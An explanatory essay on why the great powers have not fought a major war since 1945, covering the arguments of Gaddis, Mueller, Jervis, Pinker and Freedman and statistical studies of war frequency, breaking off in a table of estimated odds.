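# The Long Peace: Why the Great Powers Have Not Fought a Major War Since 1945

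## What Gaddis asked in 1986 and how he answered

The long peace is the period since 1945 in which no great powers have fought a major war against each other. The name comes from the title of a 1986 article in *International Security* by the American historian John Lewis Gaddis. Mingst and Snyder (2004) reprint a shortened version in *Essential Readings in World Politics*. Gaddis is a historian of the Cold War, the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union that lasted from the late 1940s to about 1990. The great powers had fought two world wars between 1914 and 1945, and Gaddis asked why the two strongest of them, heavily armed and openly hostile, had not fought a third in the four decades since.

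As of December 2026, the long peace has lasted eighty-one years, but it covers only war between great powers. Ng Chee Khern, in The Straits Times' *How long will Asia's 'long peace' last?* (2026), cites the Peace Research Institute Oslo's count of 65 conflicts involving at least one state in 2025, the most since the series began in 1946, with about 245,000 battle deaths. Eight of those conflicts were directly between states, twice as many as the year before. In 2026 the United States and Iran went to war, and Russia's full-scale war in Ukraine is in its fifth year. The Lowy Institute's *Stop declaring World War III* argues that today's wars overlap without converging into one. None of them has great powers fighting on both sides. James Lindsay, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Rising Threat of Great Power War and the Lessons of 1914* (November 2026), still treats such a war as a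 future danger.

### Who counts, and the trouble with Korea

A great power is one of the few states strong enough to shape events well beyond its own region. There is no sharp test, so researchers usually work from a list. The most common one comes from the Correlates of War project, an academic database of wars since 1816. *The Long Peace* (Siverson and Ward, 2002) gives its post-war members as the United States, the Soviet Union (later Russia), Britain and France, with China joining in 1950 and Germany and Japan in 1991. A major war is a war among great powers or developed countries on the scale of the world wars.

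The Korean War is a hard case because Chinese troops entered it in late 1950 and fought American, British and French forces until the armistice of July 1953. If China was already a great power, then great powers have fought each other since 1945, and they have gone seventy-three years without such a war, counting from the armistice. Otherwise, the count can start in 1945.

The Correlates of War project counts China as a major power from the Communist victory of 1949, which makes Korea one of only ten wars since 1816 with major powers on both sides. Siverson and Ward recount how J. David Singer, the project's founder, questioned China's rank at the time and then confined his analysis of the long peace to a "central system", apparently the two superpowers and their European allies. They object that Singer himself had written, with Melvin Small, that this distinction stopped making sense after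 the First World War. He does seem to have drawn the boundary to fit the result. Still, his doubt about China is reasonable, since the country had just come out of a civil war, was very poor and had no nuclear weapons. But it also fought the United States to a stalemate, which is strong evidence that it was a major power.

One can also keep 1945 as the starting point by arguing that the Korean War was too small to count, since the fighting stayed on one peninsula. But if only wars on the scale of the world wars count, the ninety-nine years from 1815 to 1914 were also a long peace, despite the Crimean and Franco-Prussian wars. Siverson and Ward make this point and add that the great powers formed about twelve pairs on average in 1947–2000, against about twenty in 1871–1913, so fewer pairs had the chance to fight. They conclude that the post-war peace was unexceptional.

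Time has weakened their case in one respect, because they were judging a peace of forty-two years, from 1947 to 1989. There have now been seventy-three years without a war of any size between great powers, while the longest earlier gap on their list lasted less than forty years and ended with the Crimean War. The strict count, which treats Korea as a war between great powers, now gives the more unusual record.

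### Two poles and the bomb

Bipolarity is a distribution of power in which two states are far stronger than any other. It is usually contrasted with multipolarity, as in Europe before 1914, when several states of comparable strength made and remade alliances.

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation. A government considering an attack weighs what it could gain against what it would lose if the victim struck back, taking into account how likely that is. In a conventional war the losses may be bearable, and a quick victory may avoid most of them. Nuclear retaliation would be so destructive that even a small chance of it outweighs almost any gain.

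The weak point of nuclear deterrence is that an attacker might destroy the victim's weapons before they can be launched. This is why a second-strike capability matters. A country with one can absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate devastatingly, for instance with missiles on submarines that the attacker cannot find. When both sides have this capability, both lose a nuclear war no matter who starts it, a situation called mutual assured destruction.

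A student essay published by E-International Relations cites several writers who doubt that Soviet planners ever accepted mutual assured destruction as a policy. But mutual assured destruction can exist without being anyone's policy, as long as both sides have enough weapons that would survive a first strike. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, and Gaddis dates its credible ability to retaliate to the end of the 1950s, so destruction was not yet mutual for roughly the first third of the period he set out to explain.

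### The causes Gaddis named

Gaddis admitted that it is awkward to explain why something did not happen. He could not reverse an accepted theory of what causes war, because scholars had not agreed on one. He turned instead to systems theory and used a definition of stability by Karl Deutsch and Singer. They called an international system stable if it is likely to keep its essential features, with no single state becoming dominant, most members surviving, and no large-scale war. Such a system corrects disturbances, somewhat as an automatic pilot keeps an aircraft level. Gaddis looked for the correcting mechanisms, first in the structure of the system and then in the behaviour of governments.

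He gave four reasons why bipolarity helped:

1. It matched the real distribution of military strength. The settlement of 1919 had made little room for the interests of Germany and Soviet Russia, two states with the capacity to upset it.
2. It was simple to run. Nineteenth-century multipolarity needed diplomats of the rank of Metternich or Bismarck, and it tended to come apart without them. With two powers and very high stakes, ordinary leaders had reason enough to be careful.
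3. Alliances lasted, because each superpower remained the main source of insecurity for the other side. Allies had little cause to shop around.
4. Defections did little damage. China changed sides twice during the Cold War without upsetting the balance, whereas before 1914 Austria's annexation of Bosnia, or a quarrel over Morocco, could shake all Europe.

The fourth point is the best because it compares similar shocks under two structures. The others fit a bipolar peace but would be hard to test against any alternative.

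Gaddis's second structural cause of the peace was that the superpowers had so little to do with each other. This contradicts a standard liberal argument that trade and contact between peoples promote peace. The two countries were on opposite sides of the earth, had no territory like Alsace-Lorraine to quarrel over, and depended on each other for nothing vital. Some evidence supports the geographical part of his argument. According to E-International Relations, Paul Diehl's study of disputes between 1816 and 1980 found that a quarter of disputes between neighbours escalated to war, compared with two per cent of disputes between states that did not share a border. Siverson and Ward also point out that the United States and Russia have never fought a war since the American republic began in 1789. Bipolarity and nuclear weapons can hardly have started a peace that old, though either may have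 sustained it once the two countries became serious rivals.

Gaddis thought structure alone could not explain the peace. He listed crises from Iran in 1946 to the Soviet shooting-down of a Korean airliner in 1983, and thought many of them would have led to war in almost any other age. He also found other explanations inadequate. The two countries were not peaceful by temperament, since between 1815 and 1980 the United States took part in eight international wars with at least a thousand battle deaths, and Russia in nineteen. Their leaders were no wiser than earlier ones. War-weariness after 1945 could not fully explain the peace either, because both countries later fought long and costly wars against third parties.

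The remaining explanation was nuclear deterrence. On this view, governments start wars when they are optimistic about the result, and that optimism returns as memories of the last war fade. Hiroshima and Nagasaki left lasting evidence of what a nuclear war would do. Fear of such a war also gave both superpowers a reason to restrain crises that others had begun, especially in the Middle East, whereas the governments of 1914 had found no way to stop a quarrel in the Balkans from spreading. Gaddis added that the deterrent effect might be just as strong with an eighth of the weapons then in existence.

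Gaddis argued by elimination, so the strength of his conclusion depends on whether he considered every plausible cause. He did not rule out a deeper change in attitudes to war itself, which Mueller (2020) puts first in *"Pax Americana" Is a Myth* and Steven Pinker includes in his history of declining violence. Nor did he rule out chance.

He named two other behavioural causes, one of which was the reconnaissance satellite. Leaders who begin wars have often misjudged the enemy's strength, and satellites made such mistakes less likely. They also made it much harder to prepare a surprise attack unseen. This worked only because each side let the other's satellites pass overhead, although E-International Relations, citing Gaddis's 1987 book, notes that both had the means to attack them. Satellites had provided this kind of view for only about two decades when he wrote, so they cannot account for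 the early crises over Berlin or Korea.

The other cause was a moderation of ideology. Lenin had judged international conflict by whether it hastened the end of capitalism. Soon after Stalin's death in 1953, Georgii Malenkov, a Soviet leader, said publicly that nuclear war would destroy world civilization. Nikita Khrushchev first condemned the idea and then built on it, arguing that revolution would do better inside the existing order. Gaddis held that no American government made it a serious political aim to eliminate the Soviet Union as a major power, whatever the military's war plans implied. A state that has put off its rival's overthrow indefinitely can live with that rival in the meantime. But Malenkov's reason was the bomb, so the moderation of ideology was in good part an indirect effect of nuclear weapons.

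### The unwritten rules

Self-correction also required habits. Gaddis thought the superpowers had arrived at five rules by custom and mutual interest, without ever writing them down.

1. Respect spheres of influence. Neither side publicly endorsed the other's sphere, but neither challenged it directly, which kept each out of the places where the other was most likely to fight.
2. Avoid direct military confrontation. The superpowers fought in Korea, Vietnam and Afghanistan, never openly against each other. Without American and Soviet troops in sustained combat, a local war had no obvious path to a general one.
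3. Use nuclear weapons only as a last resort. A sharp line between nuclear and conventional weapons gives both sides a place to stop. The United States kept to it even in years when Soviet retaliation could not have amounted to much.
4. Prefer a predictable anomaly to an unpredictable improvement. West Berlin, a divided Korea and an American naval base in Communist Cuba made little sense, but everyone knew where they stood. Tidying them up would have meant testing what the other side would tolerate.
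5. Do not undermine the other side's leadership. Neither power made a concerted effort to exploit Khrushchev's fall, Watergate or the deaths of three Soviet leaders in less than three years. A government that fears for its survival may take risks that a secure one would refuse, and a bargain needs someone in office to keep it.

The rules describe much of the Cold War well, but they are weaker as causes because Gaddis inferred them from the same restraint they are supposed to explain. They also had exceptions. Soviet pilots secretly fought American pilots over Korea. This broke the second rule, though both governments served its purpose by keeping quiet about the fighting. The breach of the first rule in 1962 was more serious. Gaddis himself says in *The New Cold War History*, a talk from 1998, that Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba in the hope of spreading Castro's revolution through Latin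 America, and it is hard to think of a more direct challenge to an American sphere of influence.

### Did the structure keep the peace?

In *The long peace, the end of the cold war* (1994), the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow challenged realism, the theory behind the structural explanation. Realists explain the conduct of states by the distribution of power among them and by anarchy, the absence of any authority above them. They expect anarchy to trap states in a security dilemma, in which whatever one state does for its own safety makes others less safe. Lebow replied that structure is "not determining". Leaders who feared the consequences of anarchy changed their behaviour, and some also meant to change the system. He pointed to the peaceful end of the Cold War and to the democratic industrial countries, which had formed a community whose members no longer expected to fight each other.

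His more specific argument, as E-International Relations reports it, is that bipolarity came too late to explain the peace during the tensest years of the Cold War, those of the Communist coup in Czechoslovakia, the Berlin blockade and the Korean War. By the usual realist measures of power, the Soviet Union was then closer to Britain than to the United States, and American estimates described its army as poorly equipped and unable to sustain a major offensive in Western Europe. Realists themselves disagree about when bipolarity began. Lebow (1999), in *The rise and fall of the Cold War in comparative perspective*, notes that Hans Morgenthau, a founder of the school, dated it to the mid-1950s at the earliest, while Kenneth Waltz and others dated it to roughly the start of the Cold War. Morgenthau also thought nuclear bipolarity could lead to peace or to war, depending on the moral qualities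 of leaders.

This weakens a strict structural theory more than it weakens Gaddis's argument, since he wrote that stability is only partly a matter of structure and put most weight on nuclear deterrence. Structure may still matter, and in a 2000 reply to critics Waltz argued that the number of great powers changes how states seek security. When there are more than two, states depend on allies as well as their own strength, so they have more to misjudge. He was describing a tendency, and the contrast between China's defections and the Bosnian annexation supports it.

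The harder problem is that the peace outlasted bipolarity. The Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, and thirty-five of the eighty-one years have passed since then. Some realists had expected trouble. Lebow quotes John Mearsheimer's 1990 warning that developments threatening to end the Cold War confrontation were dangerous. But the peace continued after the superpower balance ended, as International Policy Digest observes. A defender can answer that bipolarity kept the peace until 1991 and something else, perhaps American predominance, has kept it since. History often works like that, but this answer makes the theory less simple. Anyone who credits the whole period to a liberal international order faces the same difficulty, because, as an essay in Foreign Affairs points out, the first four decades belonged to the Cold War.

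Independence has not lasted well either, since the United States and China, now the most important pair, trade with each other on a vast scale. The structural argument may also face a further test. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Is 2026 the New 1914?*, an interview with the historian Odd Arne Westad, compares an increasingly multipolar world with the eve of the First World War. Of the main causes Gaddis named, nuclear weapons and satellites have been least affected by the change of structure.

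In 1998 Gaddis still held that nuclear weapons had stabilised the Cold War by discouraging escalation, but he now thought they had probably prolonged it too. He argued that the Soviet side was visibly losing by the early 1960s. Capitalism had revived, China and the Soviet Union had split, and the suppression of Hungary had damaged the appeal of communism. But because people had come to measure power almost entirely in warheads, the Soviet Union continued to look formidable for nearly thirty more years, even as it decayed.

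This is a conjecture, and one of the setbacks on his list, the Cuban missile crisis, could not have happened without the weapons. If he is right, the weapons stretched a Cold War of fifteen years to more than forty, and the benefit of deterrence was smaller than it seems. If they cut the yearly chance of war to a third of what it would otherwise have been, the extra years would have offset nearly all of that reduction, and any war that did come would have been nuclear.

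## Whether the peace needed nuclear weapons

Gaddis gave nuclear deterrence the most weight among the causes of the peace. About two and a half years later, the journal that had published his paper printed a direct challenge by the American political scientist John Mueller. In *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons* (1988), Mueller argued that the post-war world might well have turned out much the same if nobody had built the bomb.

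Governments built nuclear weapons partly to prevent a third world war, and no such war came. Mueller pointed out that the weapons prevented a war only if one would otherwise have happened. He thought it probably would not have, because four other restraints were already in place.

Mueller's first restraint was the memory of the Second World War. That war killed some 50 million people, almost all of them by conventional means, and most who lived through it would have dreaded another even without nuclear weapons. But the First World War had been as destructive for many of the countries in it, and the memory of it did not prevent another. Mueller explained the difference by his second restraint, contentment. In the 1930s several major powers wanted territory. After 1945 the only states able to start a world war were the United States and the Soviet Union. Each dominated its own sphere, and neither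 had a grievance worth such a war.

His third restraint was Soviet ideology, which favoured subversion, revolution and civil war over invasion. The fourth was fear of escalation. The governments that started the two world wars had expected to avoid long wars of attrition, but leaders after 1945 believed that a small clash could easily grow into an intolerable war, whether or not it became nuclear.

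### Trucks, Korea and the fifth floor

The obvious objection is that the Soviet army might have overrun Western Europe. Mueller doubted that it could have done so or that Stalin wanted to, but he argued that even a successful invasion would have left the Soviet Union in Japan's position after Pearl Harbor, with large gains and no way to stop the United States from mobilising behind its oceans. During the Second World War, American industrial production had grown by 15 per cent a year even with eight million men out of the labour force, and some munitions plants closed before the end of 1943 because they had made enough.

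Stalin knew this firsthand. The United States had sent the Soviet Union 409,526 trucks, 1,966 locomotives, 16 million pairs of boots and more than half a pound of food a day for every Soviet soldier. He also judged countries by their production figures.

Mueller saw the Korean War as a test of Western resolve. It happened despite a vast American lead in atomic weapons, so he thought it would have happened without them too. The United States responded as it did because of the lessons of the 1930s, when unopposed aggression had led to more. The Soviet side learned that the United States would fight even for a place it had called peripheral, and, in Mueller's words, "there have been no Koreas since Korea". The Americans learned something similar when their invasion of North Korea brought in China.

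This reading is hard to confirm because both superpowers tested hydrogen bombs within about three years of the outbreak of the Korean War. The decades without another Korea were therefore also the decades of the largest nuclear arsenals, and Soviet leaders may have been deterred by the experience of that war or by the weapons.

Mueller accepted that nuclear war would be worse than the Second World War. He compared the two to jumping from the 50th floor and the 5th. The higher jump is more terrifying to think about, but anyone who finds life even minimally satisfying will avoid both.

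Mueller (2018) has since added evidence from the Soviet side in *Nuclear Weapons Don't Matter*. He cites the historian Vojtech Mastny, who studied the documents extensively and concluded that nuclear deterrence was irrelevant to a war the other side did not wish to launch. Every Warsaw Pact scenario assumed that NATO would attack first. This is better evidence than anyone had in 1988. However, Soviet planners drew up those scenarios while facing American nuclear weapons, and that may partly explain their lack of interest in conquest.

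### Peace without a military balance

Mueller distinguished two kinds of stability that writers on deterrence tend to conflate. Crisis stability means that neither side gains by striking first, however tense the crisis. It depends chiefly on both sides having a second-strike capability. General stability means that both sides much prefer peace to war when they weigh all the costs and benefits.

The United States and Canada have general stability without crisis stability. The United States could attack at any time with little fear of retaliation, and the two countries have fought before. But even without a threat from Canadian missiles, any American government can see that an invasion would disrupt profitable trade, leave the United States occupying a huge territory with a resentful population, and cause turmoil at home.

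He thought the two kinds of stability between the superpowers had moved in opposite directions since the early 1960s. Accurate missiles with several warheads each had made a first strike more tempting in theory, while crises had subsided. If general stability was as strong as he believed, a change in the military balance mattered very little.

Mueller thought the peace owed its strength to a trend away from war that was much older than the bomb. The Netherlands stopped competing as a great power in 1713 and Sweden in 1721, though in 1710 each had a larger army than Britain. Switzerland fought its last battle in 1798. Peace societies appeared after 1815, but until 1914 most people regarded their members as cranks, and respectable thinkers praised war as a test of manhood or a source of moral renewal. The First World War made the peace advocates a majority. He thought that almost no one left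 in Europe except Hitler would risk another total war.

Between 1945 and 1988, the only wars among the world's 48 richest countries were the Falklands War and the Soviet invasions of Hungary and Czechoslovakia. France and Germany had spent generations fighting each other or preparing to, but by 1988 they had lost all interest in doing so. Nuclear weapons can hardly explain the peace between Spain and Italy.

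Mueller's cutoff of 48 countries is a little convenient, because Iraq and Iran, which later fought a terrible war, ranked 49th and 50th in the 1975 figures for income per head that he used. He disclosed this and noted that figures for 1985 would have lengthened the list of peaceful countries. A larger problem is that many of the 48 were American allies under American nuclear protection, so their peace is not wholly independent of nuclear weapons.

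Independent evidence supports an early start to the trend. An article in the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune reports that wars among industrialising countries fell to about a third of their earlier frequency between 1815 and 1914, and that the decline included Austria and Prussia, neither of which was a democracy. However, the period ended with the outbreak of the First World War, so the decline in the number of wars did not mean that wars became smaller.

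### What Jervis thought the bomb added

The political scientist Robert Jervis replied in the same issue of the journal with *The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons*. He accepted that the peace was real and that conventional war would be dreadful, but disagreed about how much dread of conventional war could do to keep the peace.

Mueller wrote that a country starts a war when it decides that it can profit from one. Jervis answered that a government may rationally start a war it expects to lose if it believes that not fighting would be even worse. Britain and France came out of the Second World War weaker than they went in, but they were better off than they would have been under Nazi domination, and they were right to fight. Peace therefore requires war to be worse than giving way, not just unprofitable. An all-out nuclear war is worse than almost any concession a government could make to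 avoid it.

The argument that the peace needed nuclear weapons depends on destruction that even the winner cannot escape. The Second World War destroyed the three regimes that brought it about, as Mueller said, but it did not destroy the Allies. Most people in the defeated countries survived, and many later prospered. Jervis suggested that the Russians might even think the war was worth their losses, given the power and prestige it brought them. In a conventional war, at least one side can hope to come out ahead, but after a full nuclear exchange, even the side with somewhat less damage would regret having fought.

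Nuclear weapons also work fast. A conventional war has to last a long time to do enormous damage, so either government can ask for terms when its losses get too high. A nuclear war could do that damage in days or hours, so a leader cannot plan to fight one for a few months and then decide whether to continue.

Without nuclear weapons, Jervis thought, governments would try hard to find ways to win without heavy losses. Sometimes they would succeed, as Germany did in 1939–40 and Israel in 1967, or at least believe they could. For many years most American officials thought the Soviet Union could win a conventional war in Europe that way. If it had pushed the Americans off the continent, Washington might have accepted the loss out of horror at repeating the Second World War, and Mueller's first restraint would then have helped the aggressor.

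Even satisfied states can fight because of the security dilemma. Jervis thought nuclear weapons eased this problem because neither superpower could expect all-out war to make it safer. The weapons also made crises more frightening, because an accident could now destroy a country within a day. During the Cuban missile crisis, an American U-2 spy plane strayed over the Soviet Union by mistake, and Kennedy remarked that there is always somebody "who doesn't get the word". Alexander George and Richard Smoke found that states that challenged deterrence nearly always believed they could calculate and control the risks, and the danger of accidental nuclear war makes that harder to believe.

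Jervis accepted much of Mueller's case. He agreed that the Soviet Union was basically a satisfied power, that Hitler had been exceptional, that modern states have less to gain from conquest, and that deterrence seldom requires the threat of near-total destruction. He also granted that war would be very unlikely if both sides were certain it would last for years. They disagree about how often leaders can be relied on to expect a long war. The record favours Jervis on this point, since by Mueller's own account the men who began both world wars expected short ones.

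Mueller conceded that nuclear weapons would make escalation less likely under another Hitler, or in an unprecedented crisis in Central Europe, and he called this extra insurance against an unlikely calamity. But the value of insurance depends on how long it is needed. If the chance of a major war without nuclear weapons had been only one per cent a year, the chance of at least one such war over eighty-one years would have been about 56 per cent. So even if Mueller was right that war was very unlikely in any given year, nuclear weapons could still have prevented one.

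### Pinker's better angels

In *The Better Angels of Our Nature*, the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker (2011) places Mueller's trend in a much longer history of falling violence. He describes the problem of war as a "Pacifist's Dilemma", a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma from game theory. Each side ranks the outcomes, from best to worst, as victory over a peaceful neighbour, mutual peace, mutual war and defeat by an aggressor. Whatever the other side does, attacking looks better than holding back, so both attack and end up worse off than if they had kept the peace.

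The way out is to change the payoffs. A government that punishes aggressors takes away what they would gain. Trade makes peace more valuable and, as Pinker (2013) puts it in *The Decline of War and Conceptions of Human Nature*, makes other people worth more alive than dead. Empathy makes the attacker count the victim's suffering as a loss of his own. For evidence on particular causes, Pinker relies heavily on Bruce Russett and John Oneal, whose statistical work links peace to democracy, trade and shared membership of intergovernmental organisations.

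Pinker also gives norms a large role. In the Carnegie Council's *Is the World Becoming More Peaceful?* (2012), a public conversation with the journalist Robert Kaplan, he described a shift from a morality of national grandeur to one that values individual lives. He said this shift had largely removed war from the options that governments in rich countries would consider.

Pinker doubts that nuclear weapons caused the long peace. People had wrongly predicted that smokeless powder, dynamite and chemical weapons would end war. He concludes that destructive technology deters governments only when they also value human life. He also notes that Argentina seized the Falklands from Britain, a nuclear power, in 1982, confident that Britain would not destroy Buenos Aires in retaliation. If nuclear weapons did keep the peace, he says, we would be less safe than we feel, because an accident or a misunderstanding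 could end it.

If the peace depends on deterrence, it is a fool's paradise, which is a reason to hope that deterrence is not the explanation but isn't evidence against it. The comparison with dynamite is a stronger argument, but dynamite never left the winner of a war as ruined as the loser. Nuclear retaliation also fits easily into the Pacifist's Dilemma, because it turns victory from the best outcome into one of the worst, even for a leader with no empathy.

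Kaplan pointed out that despite decades of growth, mass education and trade, East Asia in 2012 was strongly nationalist and buying submarines. Europe had also traded heavily in 1914. Pinker (2012) replied that trade was much smaller relative to national income in 1914 than after 1945, and that democracy and international organisations had spread widely since.

Lawrence Freedman, a British historian of strategy, has been Pinker's most persistent critic on deterrence. In a 2014 article, Freedman asked how far the great wars had become obsolete and objected that Pinker's low figure for twentieth-century war deaths left out those from genocide, famine and disease. He makes his main argument in *Can nuclear deterrence preserve the Long Peace between major powers?* (Engelsberg Ideas, 2015), where he contrasts a coercive peace, based on fear of escalation, with a normative peace, based on a rejection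 of violence.

Freedman thinks Pinker misuses the Falklands War. The Argentine junta expected no military response of any kind, and Britain had not tried to deter an invasion because it did not see one coming, so the war does not show that deterrence failed. The useful question is whether nuclear weapons kept some wars small or prevented others. Freedman offers the 2002 confrontation between India and Pakistan as a likely case where they did.

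Freedman also does not trust norms to hold once a war is under way. In 1939 governments observed restraints on bombing cities, sinking merchant ships and using gas. Only the restraint on gas lasted, and by 1945 leaders were ordering raids that would have appalled them at the start. A peace based on norms therefore needs to be backed by coercion. But Freedman does not expect a peace based on coercion to last indefinitely either, so he is closer to Pinker's worry than the tone of the dispute suggests.

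Freedman is more agnostic about Mueller's argument, saying in *The Interplay Between the International System and the Global Nuclear Order* that nobody can prove or disprove the claim that conventional weapons would have been enough. He thinks nuclear weapons were special because they left no doubt about their effects and so discouraged clever plans for a surprise victory. He puts more weight on alliances. The founders of NATO believed that deterrence had failed in 1914 and 1939 because the United States was absent, not because nobody had a terrible enough weapon. This explanation is a serious rival to both positions, though the American commitment might have been harder to sustain without the bomb, which was much cheaper than matching the Soviet army.

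### Ukraine and Kashmir

Six days after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Pinker published *Is Russia's war with Ukraine the end of the Long Peace?* (2022) in the Boston Globe. *Pinker's 'progress'* (2022), in Evangelicals Now, reports that he conceded the invasion had "brutally halted" the long peace, by which he meant the decline of war between states. The peace among great powers continued. Ten years earlier he had allowed for something like this, listing among the possible exceptions an ageing Putin who might swallow "a former Soviet republic or two".

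Pinker also conceded that three of the forces he credits for peace, including trade and membership of global organisations, had failed to restrain Russia. The other two, democracy and Enlightenment humanism, had little influence there. That is fair, but it creates a problem for his account of the Cold War. The Soviet Union was not a democracy either, and it traded much less with the West than Putin's Russia did. Forces too weak to prevent the invasion of Ukraine in 2022 were probably not what restrained the Soviet Union during the Cuban missile crisis in 1962.

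Mueller's argument does better, because it never depended on Russia becoming liberal. He would expect Russia and NATO to avoid fighting each other, since both fear escalation and neither has anything to gain from a general war. A believer in nuclear deterrence would expect the same, but would also expect Russia to attack neighbours outside the nuclear guarantee and not those inside it. Freedman had observed this pattern by 2015, when Russia had used force against Georgia and Ukraine but had only threatened Estonia, a NATO member. The pattern has held through nearly five years of full-scale war in Ukraine.

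Both predictions came true, so the result does not help much in choosing between them. In March 2022 President Biden ruled out sending American forces to fight Russia in Ukraine, saying that a direct clash would be World War III. That reason is equally consistent with Mueller's fear and Jervis's. A comparison with 1991 somewhat supports Jervis. When Iraq, which had no nuclear weapons, conquered Kuwait, the United States led a coalition to drive it out. But Russia is also far larger than Iraq, and the United States might have avoided a war with it even if it had no nuclear weapons.

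The way the war in Ukraine began is more informative. Russia's leaders seem to have expected Kyiv to fall within days, and their country's intense memory of 1941–45 did not deter them from a war they thought would be short. Jervis described this failure of conventional deterrence. Mueller's argument depends on leaders believing that a war would escalate, and the invasion shows that they can lose this belief when a quick victory seems possible, although Ukraine was neither a great power nor a member of an alliance.

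India and Pakistan are a test case of nuclear-armed rivals, though neither is usually counted as a great power. In April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May India struck targets in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir. The two countries exchanged missiles, drones and artillery fire and hit each other's air bases, then agreed to a ceasefire on 10 May.

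Someone who credits nuclear weapons with the peace would expect such a fight to stop early, as it did, but must also explain why India was willing to strike the Pakistani heartland at all. The usual answer is that nuclear weapons limit how far a war escalates but still allow violence below that limit. Jervis acknowledged this possibility, which makes the theory harder to refute because it then fits both the fighting and the ceasefire. Mueller would say that war can still look tempting and not very destructive outside the rich world, and that two governments with limited aims had no reason to go further. Pinker can point out that Pakistan's democracy is weak and that the two countries hardly trade.

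The history of India and Pakistan gives some support to the view that nuclear weapons kept the peace. In 1971, before either country had tested a weapon, India invaded East Pakistan and split Pakistan in two. Since both tested weapons in 1998, they have fought no comparable war, despite the Kargil war of 1999 and several grave crises. But they had also fought short wars before they had nuclear weapons. The 1971 war lasted only about two weeks, and the 1965 war only a few weeks longer. Pakistan also no longer has an eastern half for India to detach, so it might have been just as safe from being broken up in 2025 without nuclear weapons.

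## Whether the peace was luck

Mueller, Jervis and Pinker disagree about why the great powers have not fought a major war, but all three assume the reason is not luck. Large wars are rare and irregular, so a long gap between them can also occur by chance. The present gap is less surprising if gaps this long would be common even with an unchanging risk of war.

### Ninety-five wars

In the 1940s the English meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson proposed a simple model of war. In his model, a new war is equally likely to start in any year, however long the last peace has been. The sizes of wars follow a power law, meaning that the probability of a war with x deaths is proportional to x^−α for some constant α. Small wars are common and enormous ones are rare, but not nearly as rare as under a bell curve.

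In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019), the computer scientist Aaron Clauset illustrates this with people's heights. If Americans' heights followed a power law with the same average as now, 180 million of them would be 17 centimetres tall and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone walking down a line of them would pass long runs of tiny people before meeting a giant. Likewise, a long run of small wars can look like progress even when nothing has changed.

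Clauset tested the model on the 95 wars between states that the Correlates of War project lists for 1823–2003. A new war began every 1.91 years on average, and the intervals between wars were consistent with a constant risk. The sizes of wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths fitted a power law with an exponent (α) of about 1.53. At that value the theoretical average size is infinite, so the average size of the recorded wars does not converge as more wars are added.

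He then defined a large war as one in the top quarter by size, with at least 26,625 battle deaths. There were 19 of these in 1823–1939, or one every 6.2 years, and only five in 1940–2003, or one every 12.8 years. To see whether chance could produce such a drop, he kept the 95 starting dates and gave each war a size drawn at random from the list of actual war sizes. About 62 per cent of the simulated histories contained a stretch of 64 years with five or fewer large wars.

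That figure slightly overstates the role chance could have played, because it counts a quiet stretch anywhere in the record. Someone who expected a change in the 1940s, because of the bomb for instance, would look only at the years that followed. At the average rate for the whole record, a particular 64-year stretch would have five or fewer large wars about 15 per cent of the time. That probability is lower, but still too high to rule out luck.

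Clauset also asked how long the pattern would have to continue before it became convincing. He ran the simulations forward from 2003 and assumed that the real world would continue to have one large war every 12.8 years. At that rate, it would take about 100 more years for the real record to become quieter than 95 per cent of the simulated ones. With no large wars at all after 2003, the wait would have been only a few decades shorter, and the war in Ukraine has already ruled that out.

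### A change around 1950

Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, used the same 95 wars and reached a different conclusion. They modelled the sizes of all the wars, not just the largest, and looked for a change-point, a date after which the sizes follow a different distribution. The model's three parameters take one set of values before the change and another after it. The best estimate for the change was 1950, the year the Korean War began. After the change, the median war was smaller and very large wars made up a smaller share of the distribution.

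The date of the change is uncertain. *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026), which revisits the result, finds that 1939 and 1965 are also likely candidates. A change in 1939 would have come before the bomb, and one in 1965 after the worst crises of the Cold War. The paper tries to narrow the range with evidence about attitudes, an idea that came from Pinker. It finds that the frequency of the word "anti-war" in books most likely changed in 1962, and combining this evidence with the data on war sizes gives 1965. But this method works only if the sizes of wars and the vocabulary of books changed at the same time for the same reason, which the paper calls a strong assumption.

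*Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (2019) allows for more than one change and finds changes around 1910 and 1950, and possibly in the 1830s and 1990s. The two main dates bracket the world wars, which fits Siverson and Ward's view that 1914–45 was a violent interruption in a mostly peaceful record. If they are right, the years since 1950 may be a return to normal.

Results also depend on how researchers measure the size of a war. Dividing deaths by world population makes a decline much easier to find, because population has grown so fast. Clauset objects that this assumes everyone on earth is equally likely to add to any war, which would mean that doubling Canada's population makes a war in Yemen deadlier. His objection seems right if the question is whether governments have become less willing to fight, but deaths per head are still the right measure of the risk to a randomly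 chosen person.

Nygård and colleagues have the better evidence that wars between states in general changed. But most of the wars in their data were not between great powers, and a fall in the size of the typical war is weak evidence about the chance of another world war.

### Counting pairs, and what a test can miss

Siverson and Ward measured peace between pairs of great powers. Between 1816 and 2000 these pairs spent 2,660 years at peace, counting each pair separately, and those years contained 881 overlapping stretches of forty-two years. They concluded that about a third of the great powers' peacetime experience belonged to stretches as long as the Cold War peace. (One entry credits Britain and Japan with forty such stretches in ten years, but correcting it lowers the share only from 33 to 32 per cent.)

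This shows that a long peace between two particular great powers is ordinary. The long peace since 1945 is less likely, because it required every pair to stay at peace at the same time. If ten pairs each had an independent one-in-three chance of staying at peace, the chance that all ten would do so would be less than one in 50,000. Great powers fight in coalitions, so the pairs are far from independent and the true figure is much higher, though still well below a third.

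Siverson and Ward were answering the political scientist Jack Levy, who had put the chance of a 44-year peace among the great powers at about 0.5 per cent, given the record of the past five centuries. That implies a war between great powers every eight years or so. The political scientist Matthew Rendall (2022), in *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise*, puts the modern average at only about two a century. The choice of rate largely decides whether the peace looks like luck:

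| Wars counted | Past rate | Quiet period | Chance if nothing changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between great powers, past five centuries (Levy) | one in about 8 years | 44 years, 1945–1989 | 0.5% |
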